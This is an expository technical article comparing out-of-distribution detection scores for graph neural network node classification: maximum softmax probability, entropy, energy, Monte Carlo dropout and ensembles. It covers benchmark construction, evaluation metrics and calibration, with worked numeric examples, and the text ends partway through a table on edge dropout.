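# Detecting unfamiliar nodes with graph neural networks: entropy, softmax, energy, dropout and ensemble scores compared

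## How a graph neural network classifies nodes, and how detection is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network. In node classification, some nodes have class labels and the model predicts the classes of the rest. The model divides all of its probability among the classes it was trained on, so it assigns one of them even to a node unlike anything in the training data, sometimes with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging such nodes. Most methods give each node an OOD score, which should be higher for unfamiliar nodes than for familiar ones. Many of these scores are post-hoc, meaning they use the outputs of a trained classifier without changing how it is trained.

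### Message passing

The usual example is a citation network. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation, and each paper has a list of numbers, called its features, that record which words from a fixed vocabulary it contains. A node's class is the paper's topic. A graph whose nodes have features is called an attributed graph, and two matrices describe it. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two papers share an edge, and the feature matrix $X$ has one row per paper.

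Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the classifier that most of the detection studies build on, the graph convolutional network (GCN). One layer of it computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges each node has, including the one to itself. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The weight between nodes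 $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is node $i$'s edge count from $\tilde{D}$. This exchange between neighbours is called message passing.

The standard model has two layers:

$$\text{logits} = \hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}.$$

The logits are raw class scores, one per class for each node. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Since $\hat{A}$ appears twice, a paper's logits depend on its own words and on the words of papers up to two edges away.

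Information from a node's neighbours helps to classify it. In *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation*, Shchur, Mumme and colleagues (2018) trained models on only 20 labelled papers per class from the citation graph Cora. The GCN reached 81.5% accuracy, against 58.2% for an ordinary neural network that uses only the words in each paper. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap for two-layer networks, 79.8% against 55.9%, and describes graph convolution as mixing each node's features with those of nearby nodes.

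### What the mixing does to an unfamiliar node

OOD detection was developed mainly on images, which a detector can judge independently of one another. Nodes in a graph are not independent. In *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) write the logits as a function of a node and its ego-graph, meaning everything within a certain number of steps of it. A detector's judgment of one node therefore depends on other nodes, which may be OOD themselves.

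For example, suppose a one-layer GCN has two classes and no nonlinear function, and every node in the graph has three neighbours. Every $d$ is then 4 and every weight is 1/4. Suppose also that, judged by their words alone, a familiar paper on topic 1 scores (4, 0) and a paper on an unfamiliar subject scores (0, 0).

- A familiar paper among familiar papers on its own topic keeps its logits of (4, 0), and softmax gives topic 1 a probability of 98%.
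- The alien paper, if it cites those same familiar papers, gets logits of (3, 0) and a probability of 95%. Its neighbours have all but hidden it.
- A familiar paper with three alien neighbours drops to (1, 0), or 73%, and now looks suspicious though nothing is wrong with it.

It is debatable whether this spreading is a defect. *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) proposes axioms for how uncertainty should behave on a graph, and one of them requires such spreading: a node whose own features support a confident prediction should make its neighbours more certain, and a node with anomalous features should make them less certain. The axiom assumes homophily, the tendency of edges to join similar nodes. A single node's homophily is the share of its neighbours that belong to its class. A graph is homophilic if most of its edges join nodes of the same class, and heterophilic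 if most do not.

Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, point out that class homophily is the wrong quantity for judging the mixing. The relevant quantity is how often edges connect familiar nodes to unfamiliar ones. Two papers from different known classes can cite each other freely without harming detection, because both are familiar. An OOD node can also have mostly familiar neighbours in an otherwise strongly homophilic graph. In a benchmark, the frequency of edges between familiar and unfamiliar nodes depends on how the tester created the unfamiliar ones.

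### What counts as out-of-distribution

An in-distribution (ID) node comes from the same distribution as the training nodes, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) node comes from a different one. Data can differ in several ways, so the tester has to decide which differences count. For example, a 2020 paper on a long-established topic is ID if the aim is to find new topics, but OOD if the aim is to find papers newer than the training papers.

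Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a paper halfway between two topics stays ambiguous however many papers the model trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The uncertainty about OOD nodes is epistemic, so in theory an epistemic measure should detect such nodes best. In practice the two kinds are hard to separate. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, note that both kinds affect the entropy of a prediction and its highest class probability.

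Studies also differ in whether the training graph includes the OOD nodes, and this choice can change which method performs best. In the transductive setting, the graph includes them without labels, and their features reach the labelled nodes through the edges. In the inductive setting, researchers remove the OOD nodes and all their edges before training and restore them for the test. Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024), in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, argue for the inductive setting because in practice nobody has the OOD data in advance.

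### How testers make OOD nodes

Benchmark graphs do not come with their OOD nodes marked, so every study has to manufacture them.

The most common test withholds some classes, here paper topics, from training and counts papers on those topics as OOD. On PubMed, Fuchsgruber and colleagues withhold one of three classes, which leaves 11,842 of 19,717 nodes as ID. They withhold either the last classes in the dataset's numbering or the classes whose nodes have the most neighbours from other classes. Because papers on the same topic cite each other, the OOD nodes tend to form clusters.

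A second way to create unfamiliar nodes is to replace their features with noise. Fuchsgruber and colleagues do this to a randomly chosen half of the nodes, using three strengths of noise. The mildest includes each word with a probability equal to its frequency in the whole dataset, so the result looks like a plausible but scrambled paper. A stronger version includes every word with probability one half. The strongest replaces the zeros and ones with draws from a normal distribution, which gives values that real word features can't take. Because the nodes are chosen at random, about half of an average node's neighbours are OOD, and the mixing described in the toy case is at its worst. Wu and colleagues instead create unfamiliar features by random interpolation.

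To create a shift in structure, Wu and colleagues keep the original graph as ID data and generate a second one from a stochastic block model, which connects two nodes with a probability that depends on their groups. All the OOD nodes are in the second graph, so no edge joins an ID node to an OOD node, and averaging over neighbours cannot mix their information. Cai and colleagues instead rewire edges within one graph, keeping each node's number of neighbours fixed.

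Splitting papers by publication date gives a more natural shift. On ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, Wu and colleagues treat papers from before 2015 as ID and those from 2018, 2019 and 2020 as OOD. Vocabulary, citation habits and the balance of topics all change together, so the test is realistic but its results are harder to explain.

Finally, a tester can split the existing nodes by their position in the graph. Fuchsgruber and colleagues treat the half with the lowest homophily as OOD and train on the rest. They do the same with nodes of low PageRank, a measure of centrality that is high for nodes with many well-connected neighbours. They doubt that the PageRank test is informative, since a classifier has no obvious reason to be less sure of a paper that few others cite. Many methods also average with weights that favour well-connected nodes, so they can do well on this test regardless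 of how good their uncertainty estimates are.

### The graphs

Studies often use the same few graphs. Cora, CoraML, CiteSeer and PubMed are citation networks. In the two Coauthor graphs, as described by Shchur and colleagues, nodes are researchers and edges link those who have written a paper together. The features are keywords from a researcher's papers, and the class is the field in which the researcher is most active. In the two Amazon graphs, nodes are products and edges link products that customers often buy together. The features are words from reviews, and the class is the product category. The *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) supplies ogbn-arxiv, whose classes are 40 subject areas of computer science. Its official split is by date, and a GCN is less accurate on that split than on a random one.

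| Graph | Nodes | Neighbours per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 4.0 | 7 |
| CoraML | 2,995 | 5.4 | 7 |
| CiteSeer | 4,230 | 2.5 | 6 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Coauthor CS | 18,333 | 8.9 | 15 |
| Coauthor Physics | 34,493 | 14.4 | 5 |
| Amazon Photo | 7,650 | 31.1 | 8 |
| Amazon Computers | 13,752 | 35.8 | 10 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 13.8 | 40 |

The neighbour counts are calculated from the published numbers of nodes and edges, ignoring the direction of citations. The figures for Cora come from Kipf and Welling, those for ogbn-arxiv from *Scale-aware Message Passing For Graph Node Classification* (2024), and the rest from Fuchsgruber and colleagues. An Amazon product has on average about fourteen times as many neighbours as a CiteSeer paper, so any method that averages over neighbours uses far more of them for each product. All the graphs for which Fuchsgruber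 and colleagues report homophily are homophilic, with figures ranging from 77.7% on Amazon Computers to 94.9% on CiteSeer.

Scores from different papers can be hard to compare because the papers may use different versions of the same dataset. CiteSeer has 4,230 nodes in the table, 3,327 in Kipf and Welling's version, and 2,110 in that of Shchur and colleagues, who keep only the largest connected piece of each graph. Results also depend on how the nodes are divided into training and test sets. Shchur and colleagues ran the same classifiers on two divisions of equal size, and the classifier that scored best on Cora and CiteSeer with the first division scored below the plain GCN on both datasets with the second. A gap of about a point on a single division is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

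### AUROC, AUPR and FPR95

Suppose a detector scores five papers. Three are ID, with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and two are OOD, with scores of 0.5 and 0.6.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD node scores higher than a random ID node, with ties counting half. Each OOD paper here scores higher than the ID papers at 0.1 and 0.3 but lower than the one at 0.7, so the detector ranks four of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 66.7%. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the score places OOD nodes below ID nodes more often than above them.

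AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on which group the tester calls positive. If OOD is the positive class, the tester goes down the list from the highest score and records the precision at each OOD node, meaning the share of nodes so far that are OOD. The list of five papers starts with ID, OOD, OOD, so the precisions are 1/2 and 2/3, and their average gives an AUPR of 58.3%. If ID is the positive class, the tester starts from the lowest score, and the same papers give 86.7%. AUPR also depends on the proportions of the two groups. If each ID paper had nine extra copies with the same score, AUROC would stay at 66.7%, but AUPR for the OOD class would fall to about 13%.

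FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, also has two conventions, and a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which one it follows. Wu and colleagues and Cai and colleagues set the threshold so that at least 95% of ID nodes pass, then report the share of OOD nodes that also pass. With only three ID papers, all three must pass, which puts the threshold at 0.7. Both OOD papers then pass too, so FPR95 is 100%. Other studies set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD nodes and report the share of ID nodes wrongly flagged. Catching both OOD papers means flagging every paper that scores 0.5 or higher, including one of the three ID papers, so FPR95 is 33.3%.

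### Setting a threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score or multiplying them all by a thousand doesn't change it. This makes it convenient for comparing methods whose scores have different units, but it doesn't provide a threshold for deciding whether to flag a node with a score of, say, 0.55.

Practitioners usually set the threshold without OOD examples. They hold back some ID nodes from training, score them, and use the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. With 200 such validation nodes, the threshold is the 190th score in ascending order, and the detector flags any later node that scores above it. About 5% of future ID nodes will then raise a false alarm. In a graph with 10,000 ID nodes and 100 OOD nodes, that means about 500 false alarms and at most 100 correct detections.

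The 5% false-alarm rate also holds only if later ID nodes and their neighbourhoods resemble those in the validation set. In the toy case above, a familiar paper's confidence fell from 98% to 73% only because its neighbours were unfamiliar. A threshold set on a graph without OOD nodes can therefore give more false alarms once such nodes join the graph. Cai and colleagues list controlling this error rate, under explicit assumptions about how the graph was sampled, as future work.

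A decent AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful threshold either. Cai and colleagues tested the model from *Graph Posterior Network* on synthetic graphs with new classes. The model is an evidential classifier, meaning that it outputs a distribution over class probabilities. On graphs where edges were unrelated to class, it reached an AUROC of 61.1%, but the threshold that kept 95% of ID nodes also accepted 91.6% of OOD nodes, compared with 95% for random scores.

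## Scores from one prediction: entropy, maximum softmax probability and energy

The simplest detectors need only the logits of a trained classifier. Maximum softmax probability, predictive entropy and energy are three standard baselines of this kind. The first two depend only on the softmax probabilities. Energy also depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, and it is debatable whether that level carries useful information.

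### The three formulas

Let $z_1, \dots, z_C$ be a node's logits over $C$ classes, and let $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ be its softmax probabilities. With natural logarithms, the three OOD scores are

$$-\mathrm{MSP} = -\max_c p_c, \qquad H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad E = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}.$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the predicted class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for image, text and speech classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They found that MSP can be a poor measure of confidence but still rank inputs well. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average MSP of 91%, but MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Their text experiments most resemble the left-out-class tests on citation graphs, because the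 researchers withheld whole subjects from training. The AUROC was 75% when they withheld five of 20 newsgroup subjects, and 95% when they withheld 12 of 52 news subjects.

Predictive entropy, $H$, measures how widely the probabilities spread over the classes. It is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability, and it peaks at $\log C$ when all classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equal to $\log C - H$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the prediction from a uniform one, which ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. This score's results were highly correlated with those of MSP.

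Energy-based models give each input a number $E$, its energy, and treat $e^{-E}$ as proportional to the input's probability density, so likely inputs have low energy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that the logits of any classifier define such a density. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing MSP with energy in trained image classifiers. They tested this on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The change lowered FPR95, here the share of OOD images accepted, from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and MSP had the higher AUROC on two of the six OOD sets.

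### The same formulas on a graph

These formulas stay the same when the classifier is a graph network. Wu and colleagues, for example, compute energy from a GCN's logits with the same expression. Only the logits differ, because message passing mixes the neighbours' features into them.

In the one-layer example from the previous section, the alien paper's own words give it logits of (0, 0) and an energy of −0.69, well above the −4.02 of a familiar paper with logits of (4, 0). After mixing with three familiar neighbours, the alien paper has logits of (3, 0) and its energy drops to −3.05. The familiar paper with three alien neighbours has logits of (1, 0) and an energy of −1.31, so it now ranks as more suspicious than the alien paper. MSP and entropy give the same wrong order, so switching between the three scores does not undo the mixing. Wu and colleagues also average each node's energy with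 that of its neighbours after the classifier has run.

### How energy differs from the other two

Suppose one node has logits (4, 1, 0) and another has (8, 5, 4), which is 4 more for every class. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax formula by $e^4$, and the factor cancels. The two nodes therefore have the same probabilities, MSP and entropy, but their energies differ by 4.

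| Logits | MSP | Entropy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 0) | 0.936 | 0.274 | −4.07 |
| (8, 5, 4) | 0.936 | 0.274 | −8.07 |
| (4, 4, 0) | 0.495 | 0.739 | −4.70 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.975 | −1.55 |

Taking the logarithm of MSP gives the exact relation between the two scores:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP} = z_{\max} - \log \sum_k e^{z_k} = z_{\max} + E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \log \mathrm{MSP} - z_{\max}.$$

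For the first node, log 0.936 is −0.07, and subtracting the largest logit, 4, gives −4.07.

Liu and colleagues use this identity to argue against MSP. Familiar inputs tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, and these partly cancel when added to give log MSP. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number had nearly equal MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

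The identity also implies that if two nodes have the same largest logit, the one with the more confident prediction has the higher energy, and so looks less familiar. In the table, (4, 4, 0) is tied between two classes, and both MSP and entropy rank it as more suspicious than (4, 1, 0). Energy ranks it as less suspicious, because a higher logit for any known class lowers the energy. This is appropriate for a paper halfway between two known topics, which is ambiguous but not unfamiliar, but not for a paper on a new subject whose vocabulary happens to raise several logits.

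Because of this difference, Fuchsgruber and colleagues can use entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty and energy to measure epistemic uncertainty. For a plain GCN, they compute both from the same logits, so its aleatoric and epistemic results differ only in the formula used.

Because MSP is at least $1/C$, $-E$ lies between the largest logit, $z_{\max}$, and $z_{\max} + \log C$. With the seven classes of Cora, the gap between $-E$ and $z_{\max}$ is at most 1.95. If the largest logits vary between nodes by much more than that, ranking nodes by energy is nearly the same as ranking them by their largest logit.

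### When MSP and entropy disagree

With two classes, MSP and entropy rank nodes in the same order, because entropy falls as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1. On PubMed, for example, withholding one of the three classes leaves a two-class classifier, so the two scores have the same AUROC.

With more classes, MSP and entropy can rank predictions differently. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0), where the zeros stand for negligible probabilities, is more suspicious by MSP than (0.65, 0.117, 0.117, 0.117), since 0.6 is below 0.65. But the second prediction is more suspicious by entropy, which is 1.03 compared with 0.67 for the first. MSP depends only on the largest probability, while entropy is also higher when the remaining probability is spread widely over the other classes.

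The better order depends on the unfamiliar nodes. A paper on a new topic that mixes two known topics equally tends to produce the first pattern, while a paper that resembles no known topic in particular tends to produce the second.

The choice between MSP and entropy matters most for uncertain predictions over many classes. When the MSP is $m \geq 0.5$, entropy can still vary by $(1-m)\log(C-1)$, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other $C-1$ classes. This range is 0.09 at an MSP of 0.95 with seven classes, but 1.47 at an MSP of 0.6 with the 40 classes of ogbn-arxiv.

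### Whether training lowers the energy of familiar nodes

Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect low energy on familiar nodes. Their Proposition 1 states that gradient descent on the classification loss will "overall decrease" the energy of any in-distribution node. The proof follows an argument by Liu and colleagues, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) repeats the claim for classifiers in general.

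The argument starts from the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_y$ for a node of true class $y$. A gradient step raises the logit of the true class and lowers the others. Energy depends on all the logits, so these changes have opposite effects on it, and the proof does not establish which effect is larger. To address this, Liu and colleagues say that the true class dominates the sum inside the energy formula, which is plausible for a correctly classified input but not for a misclassified one.

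The net effect is easy to calculate in an idealised case where a gradient step can change one node's logits freely. The derivative of the loss with respect to $z_c$ is $p_c - 1$ for the true class and $p_c$ for every other class. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the true class's logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and each other logit by $-\eta p_c$. The derivative of energy with respect to $z_c$ is $-p_c$. For a small step, the change in energy is

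$$\Delta E \approx -\eta\left(p_y - \sum_c p_c^2\right).$$

Energy falls only if the true class's probability exceeds the sum of the squared probabilities. That sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest one. Energy therefore falls if the classifier already ranks the true class first, unless all classes are equally likely. In that case, the true class's probability equals the sum, and a small step leaves the energy unchanged to first order.

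If the classifier is confidently wrong, the energy rises. For logits (4, 1, 0), the squared probabilities sum to 0.879. When the first class is the true one, its probability of 0.936 is above that sum, so the energy falls at a rate of $0.057\eta$. When the second class is the true one, its probability of 0.047 is below the sum, so the energy rises at a rate of $0.832\eta$. A misclassified training node is still an ID node, so the proposition does not hold for every ID node at every step.

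It works better as a description of a whole training run. Suppose a node's true class is the first and its logits start at (0, 0, 0), which give an energy of −1.10. Repeated free steps take the logits through values such as (4, −2, −2), with an energy of −4.00. A network that fits its training labels would therefore end up with lower energy on the nodes it learned from.

Detection, however, requires an energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar nodes, and Proposition 1 concerns only the familiar ones. A real network computes every node's logits with the same weights, so a weight update that lowers the energy of a training node may also lower the energy of an OOD node.

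### What determines the level of the energy

The proposition also has a more basic problem. Adding a constant to all of a node's logits leaves its probabilities, and therefore its loss, unchanged, but lowers its energy by that constant. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that the constant can differ for every input. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every node's probabilities but rank the nodes in opposite orders by energy.

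*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* uses the overall level of the logits, which has no effect on classification, to represent the density of the inputs. According to Liu and colleagues, this approach trains the network to maximise the likelihood of the inputs, which is difficult and can be unstable. Ordinary classifier training doesn't include this step, so it doesn't fit the density implied by the energy to the data.

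Wu and colleagues also use the same freedom to prove their Proposition 3, which concerns an optional training term that pushes the energies of ID and OOD nodes to chosen levels. To show that this term need not harm classification, they add a constant to a node's logits, which changes its energy but not its softmax probabilities. But this also means that minimising the classification loss alone cannot guarantee a particular energy.

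A second identity isolates the part that the loss leaves free. For every class, $\log p_c = z_c + E$. Averaging over the classes gives

$$E = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log p_c - \bar z,$$

where $\bar z$ is the node's mean logit. The first term depends only on the probabilities, and the second is the overall level. For both (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4), the first term is −2.40. The mean logits are 1.67 and 5.67, which account for the whole difference in energy.

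The training procedure can still restrain the level even though the loss does not. The derivatives of the loss with respect to a node's logits add up to zero, so a gradient step taken directly on the logits leaves their mean unchanged. Plain gradient descent on a GCN also leaves the average of the output layer's weight vectors unchanged. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks that average towards zero. Fuchsgruber and colleagues use weight decay but train with Adam, which rescales the update of each weight separately and can therefore move the average.

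If every node's mean logit were zero, energy would equal the average of the log softmax probabilities, which is especially sensitive to the smallest probabilities. Energy could still detect OOD nodes better than MSP or entropy, but only because it summarises the same probabilities differently. Any further advantage must come from differences in the mean logit between nodes, which depend on the initial weights, the optimiser and the weight decay as well as the data.

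### Calibration and underconfidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of its predictions with an MSP of 0.8 should be correct. The usual correction for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and one below 1 sharpens them, but neither changes the predicted class. Practitioners choose the $T$ that minimises the classification loss on labelled nodes held back from training.

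Graph networks are often underconfident on familiar nodes, unlike image classifiers, which tend to be overconfident. In *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared confidence with accuracy for GCNs on seven citation, co-authorship and co-purchase graphs. The networks were generally right more often than their confidence implied, except on Coauthor Physics, where they were well calibrated.

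More recent work reports the same tendency and large differences between graphs. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, measured expected calibration error on 18 graphs. This measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. A single temperature reduced the error from 19.6% to 3.1% on Cora, but only from 21.9% to 21.6% on Texas, a small heterophilic graph. Huang (2026), in *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation*, found that one temperature lowered a GCN's classification loss on Cora from 0.629 to 0.564 but did not improve it on Amazon Computers or Amazon Photo.

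A single temperature corrects some nodes poorly because nodes differ in how much correction they need. Hsu and colleagues found that calibration was worse for nodes far from any training node and for nodes less confident than their neighbours. Tae and colleagues prove that two nodes with identical logits can need different temperatures if neighbours of the same class make one prediction more reliable than the other. In Huang's tests, a single temperature left some groups of nodes overconfident and others underconfident. Setting each node's temperature from measures such as its agreement with its neighbours lowered the loss by a further 1.8%.

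Underconfidence does not necessarily make a network worse at detection. AUROC stays the same if familiar and unfamiliar nodes lose confidence without changing their ranking by score. A fixed rule such as "flag every node with an MSP below 0.7" would raise many false alarms, but a threshold based on the scores of validation nodes adjusts for the lower confidence.

The more serious problem is a network that is underconfident on familiar nodes and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, because this narrows the gap between them. Fuchsgruber and colleagues note that earlier studies found underconfidence on ID data, and that a network can become overconfident far from its training data. Energy scores can also show overconfidence, because energy can fall without limit on extreme inputs. Calibrating a network on labelled ID nodes does not directly check its confidence on unfamiliar ones.

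### How temperature changes the rankings

Changing the temperature can change the order in which MSP or entropy ranks the nodes if there are more than two classes, but never if there are only two. For example, two nodes with logits (8, 7, 0, 0) and (8, 6, 6, 6) have MSPs of 0.731 and 0.711 at $T = 1$, so the second looks slightly more unfamiliar. Lowering the temperature, which is how an underconfident network is corrected, can reverse this. At $T = 0.5$ the MSPs are 0.881 and 0.948, so the first looks more unfamiliar.

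Such reversals seem to have little effect in practice. Tae and colleagues ranked nodes by MSP, rejected the least confident ones and measured accuracy on the rest, averaging over their 18 graphs. When they kept 80% of the nodes, accuracy was 71.94% without temperature scaling and 72.05% with it. Their own method, which gives each node its own temperature, reached 72.11%. The test covered mistakes on known classes rather than detection of OOD nodes, but it suggests that temperature scaling changes MSP values without changing the ranking of nodes much.

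For energy, Liu and colleagues write the temperature into the formula:

$$E_T = -T \log \sum_c e^{z_c/T}.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, $E_T$ approaches minus the largest logit. As $T$ becomes very large, $E_T$ approaches $-T\log C - \bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the mean logit. The term $-T\log C$ is the same for every node, so in this limit the ranking depends only on $\bar z$.

Liu and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 1,000 on images and found that detection got worse. They attribute this to more uniform predictions, which make the energies of ID and OOD inputs harder to distinguish, and they recommend $T = 1$. Judging from the formula, another reason may be that at high temperatures, energy ranks inputs approximately by their mean logit, which the classification loss leaves unconstrained. Fuchsgruber and colleagues also use $T = 1$ for all their energy-based methods.

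### Cost

All three scores need only one run of the trained network (a forward pass), which produces the logits of every node in the graph. Computing a score from the logits then takes a few operations per class for each node. Wu and colleagues timed inference on Cora at 0.013 seconds with MSP and 0.016 seconds with energy, and on the much larger ogbn-arxiv at 0.173 and 0.192 seconds. The evidential model from *Graph Posterior Network* took 40.3 seconds on Cora and ran out of memory on ogbn-arxiv. It also needs its own training procedure, unlike the three post-hoc scores.

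## Scores from repeated predictions: dropout and ensembles

Entropy, MSP and energy are all computed from one set of trained weights. Training from a different random start would have produced other weights that fit the training labels about as well but might give an unfamiliar node a different class. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles check for this by collecting several predictions for each node. If the predictions differ, the training data did not determine the node's class.

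### The two procedures

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of a network to zero at every step. Practitioners normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on and treating the varying outputs as samples from an approximate Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the weights that the data support. Applied to a GCN, the procedure described in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) has four steps:

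1. Train one GCN with dropout in the usual way.
2. Leave dropout on, draw random masks and run a forward pass, which gives class probabilities for every node in the graph.
3. Repeat with new masks until each node has $M$ predictions.
4. Average the $M$ sets of probabilities and compute a score.

A deep ensemble uses separately trained networks instead of random masks. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, describe the standard recipe:

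1. Train $M$ networks with the same architecture on the same data, each from different random weights.
2. Run each network once, with dropout off.
3. Average the $M$ sets of probabilities and compute a score.

Both methods give each node $M$ predictions, one from each member (a dropout pass or a trained network). Ensembles usually have five or ten members, because each member needs its own training run. Dropout studies often use 20 to 100 passes.

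Monte Carlo dropout is a post-hoc method for any classifier trained with dropout. An ensemble is post-hoc only in a loose sense. Each network is trained as usual, but turning a single trained classifier into an ensemble of $M$ networks requires the training data and $M-1$ more training runs.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

Let $p_m$ be member $m$'s class probabilities for a node and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy of the average splits into two parts:

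$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

Disagreement is the usual score for epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from $\bar p$, so it is never negative and is zero only when all members predict the same probabilities. Three examples with two members and two classes show how the parts vary.

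| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average prediction, (0.5, 0.5), so total entropy cannot distinguish them. In the first row, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different class, while in the second, both members assign similar probabilities to the two classes.

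Each method therefore yields at least two scores, and a results table with a row labelled "dropout" or "ensemble" must state which one it reports. Papers also use the terms inconsistently. For example, *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) averages over dropout passes and uses the entropy of the result as its estimate of "model uncertainty", a term that other papers use for disagreement. The first two rows both have an entropy of 0.693, but their disagreement scores are 0.368 and 0.

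The formula also separates the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than their names suggest. Suppose a node is so unfamiliar that the members' probabilities for the first of two classes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The total uncertainty is then 0.693, of which 0.5 is aleatoric and only 0.193 is disagreement. *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves that the aleatoric part is also larger when the predictions are spread evenly over more than two classes. An aleatoric score can therefore flag an OOD node, even though the node is unfamiliar rather than ambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty should also shrink as the data grows, but *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues, 2026) found that disagreement in ordinary graph ensembles did not do so consistently.

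### What to drop on a graph

An image network offers only its inputs and units to drop, but a graph network also has edges. Hasanzadeh, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Connection Sampling*, write the options in a common form. Ordinary dropout changes a GCN layer to

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat A\,(Z \odot H^{(l)})\,W^{(l)}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix of zeros and ones and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In the first layer this removes words from papers, and in later layers it removes hidden units. A node sends the same thinned-out row to all its neighbours.

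DropEdge (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead deletes a random share of the edges at each pass through the training data and recomputes the normalised matrix $\hat A$ from those that remain. Rong and colleagues designed it to make deep GCNs easier to train, and they switch it off for validation and testing. Hasanzadeh and colleagues argue that random edge removal can also stay on at test time, with the same Bayesian interpretation as dropout. They generalise both techniques by drawing a separate mask for each edge and each unit.

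The one-layer example from the first section suggests why dropping edges might help detection. Suppose each of a paper's three edges disappears with probability one half, while the paper's neighbours keep all their other edges.

| Paper | Confidence with all edges | Average confidence with random edges | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, familiar neighbours | 98% | 97% | 0.001 |
| Alien, familiar neighbours | 95% | 82% | 0.055 |
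| Familiar, alien neighbours | 73% | 84% | 0.025 |

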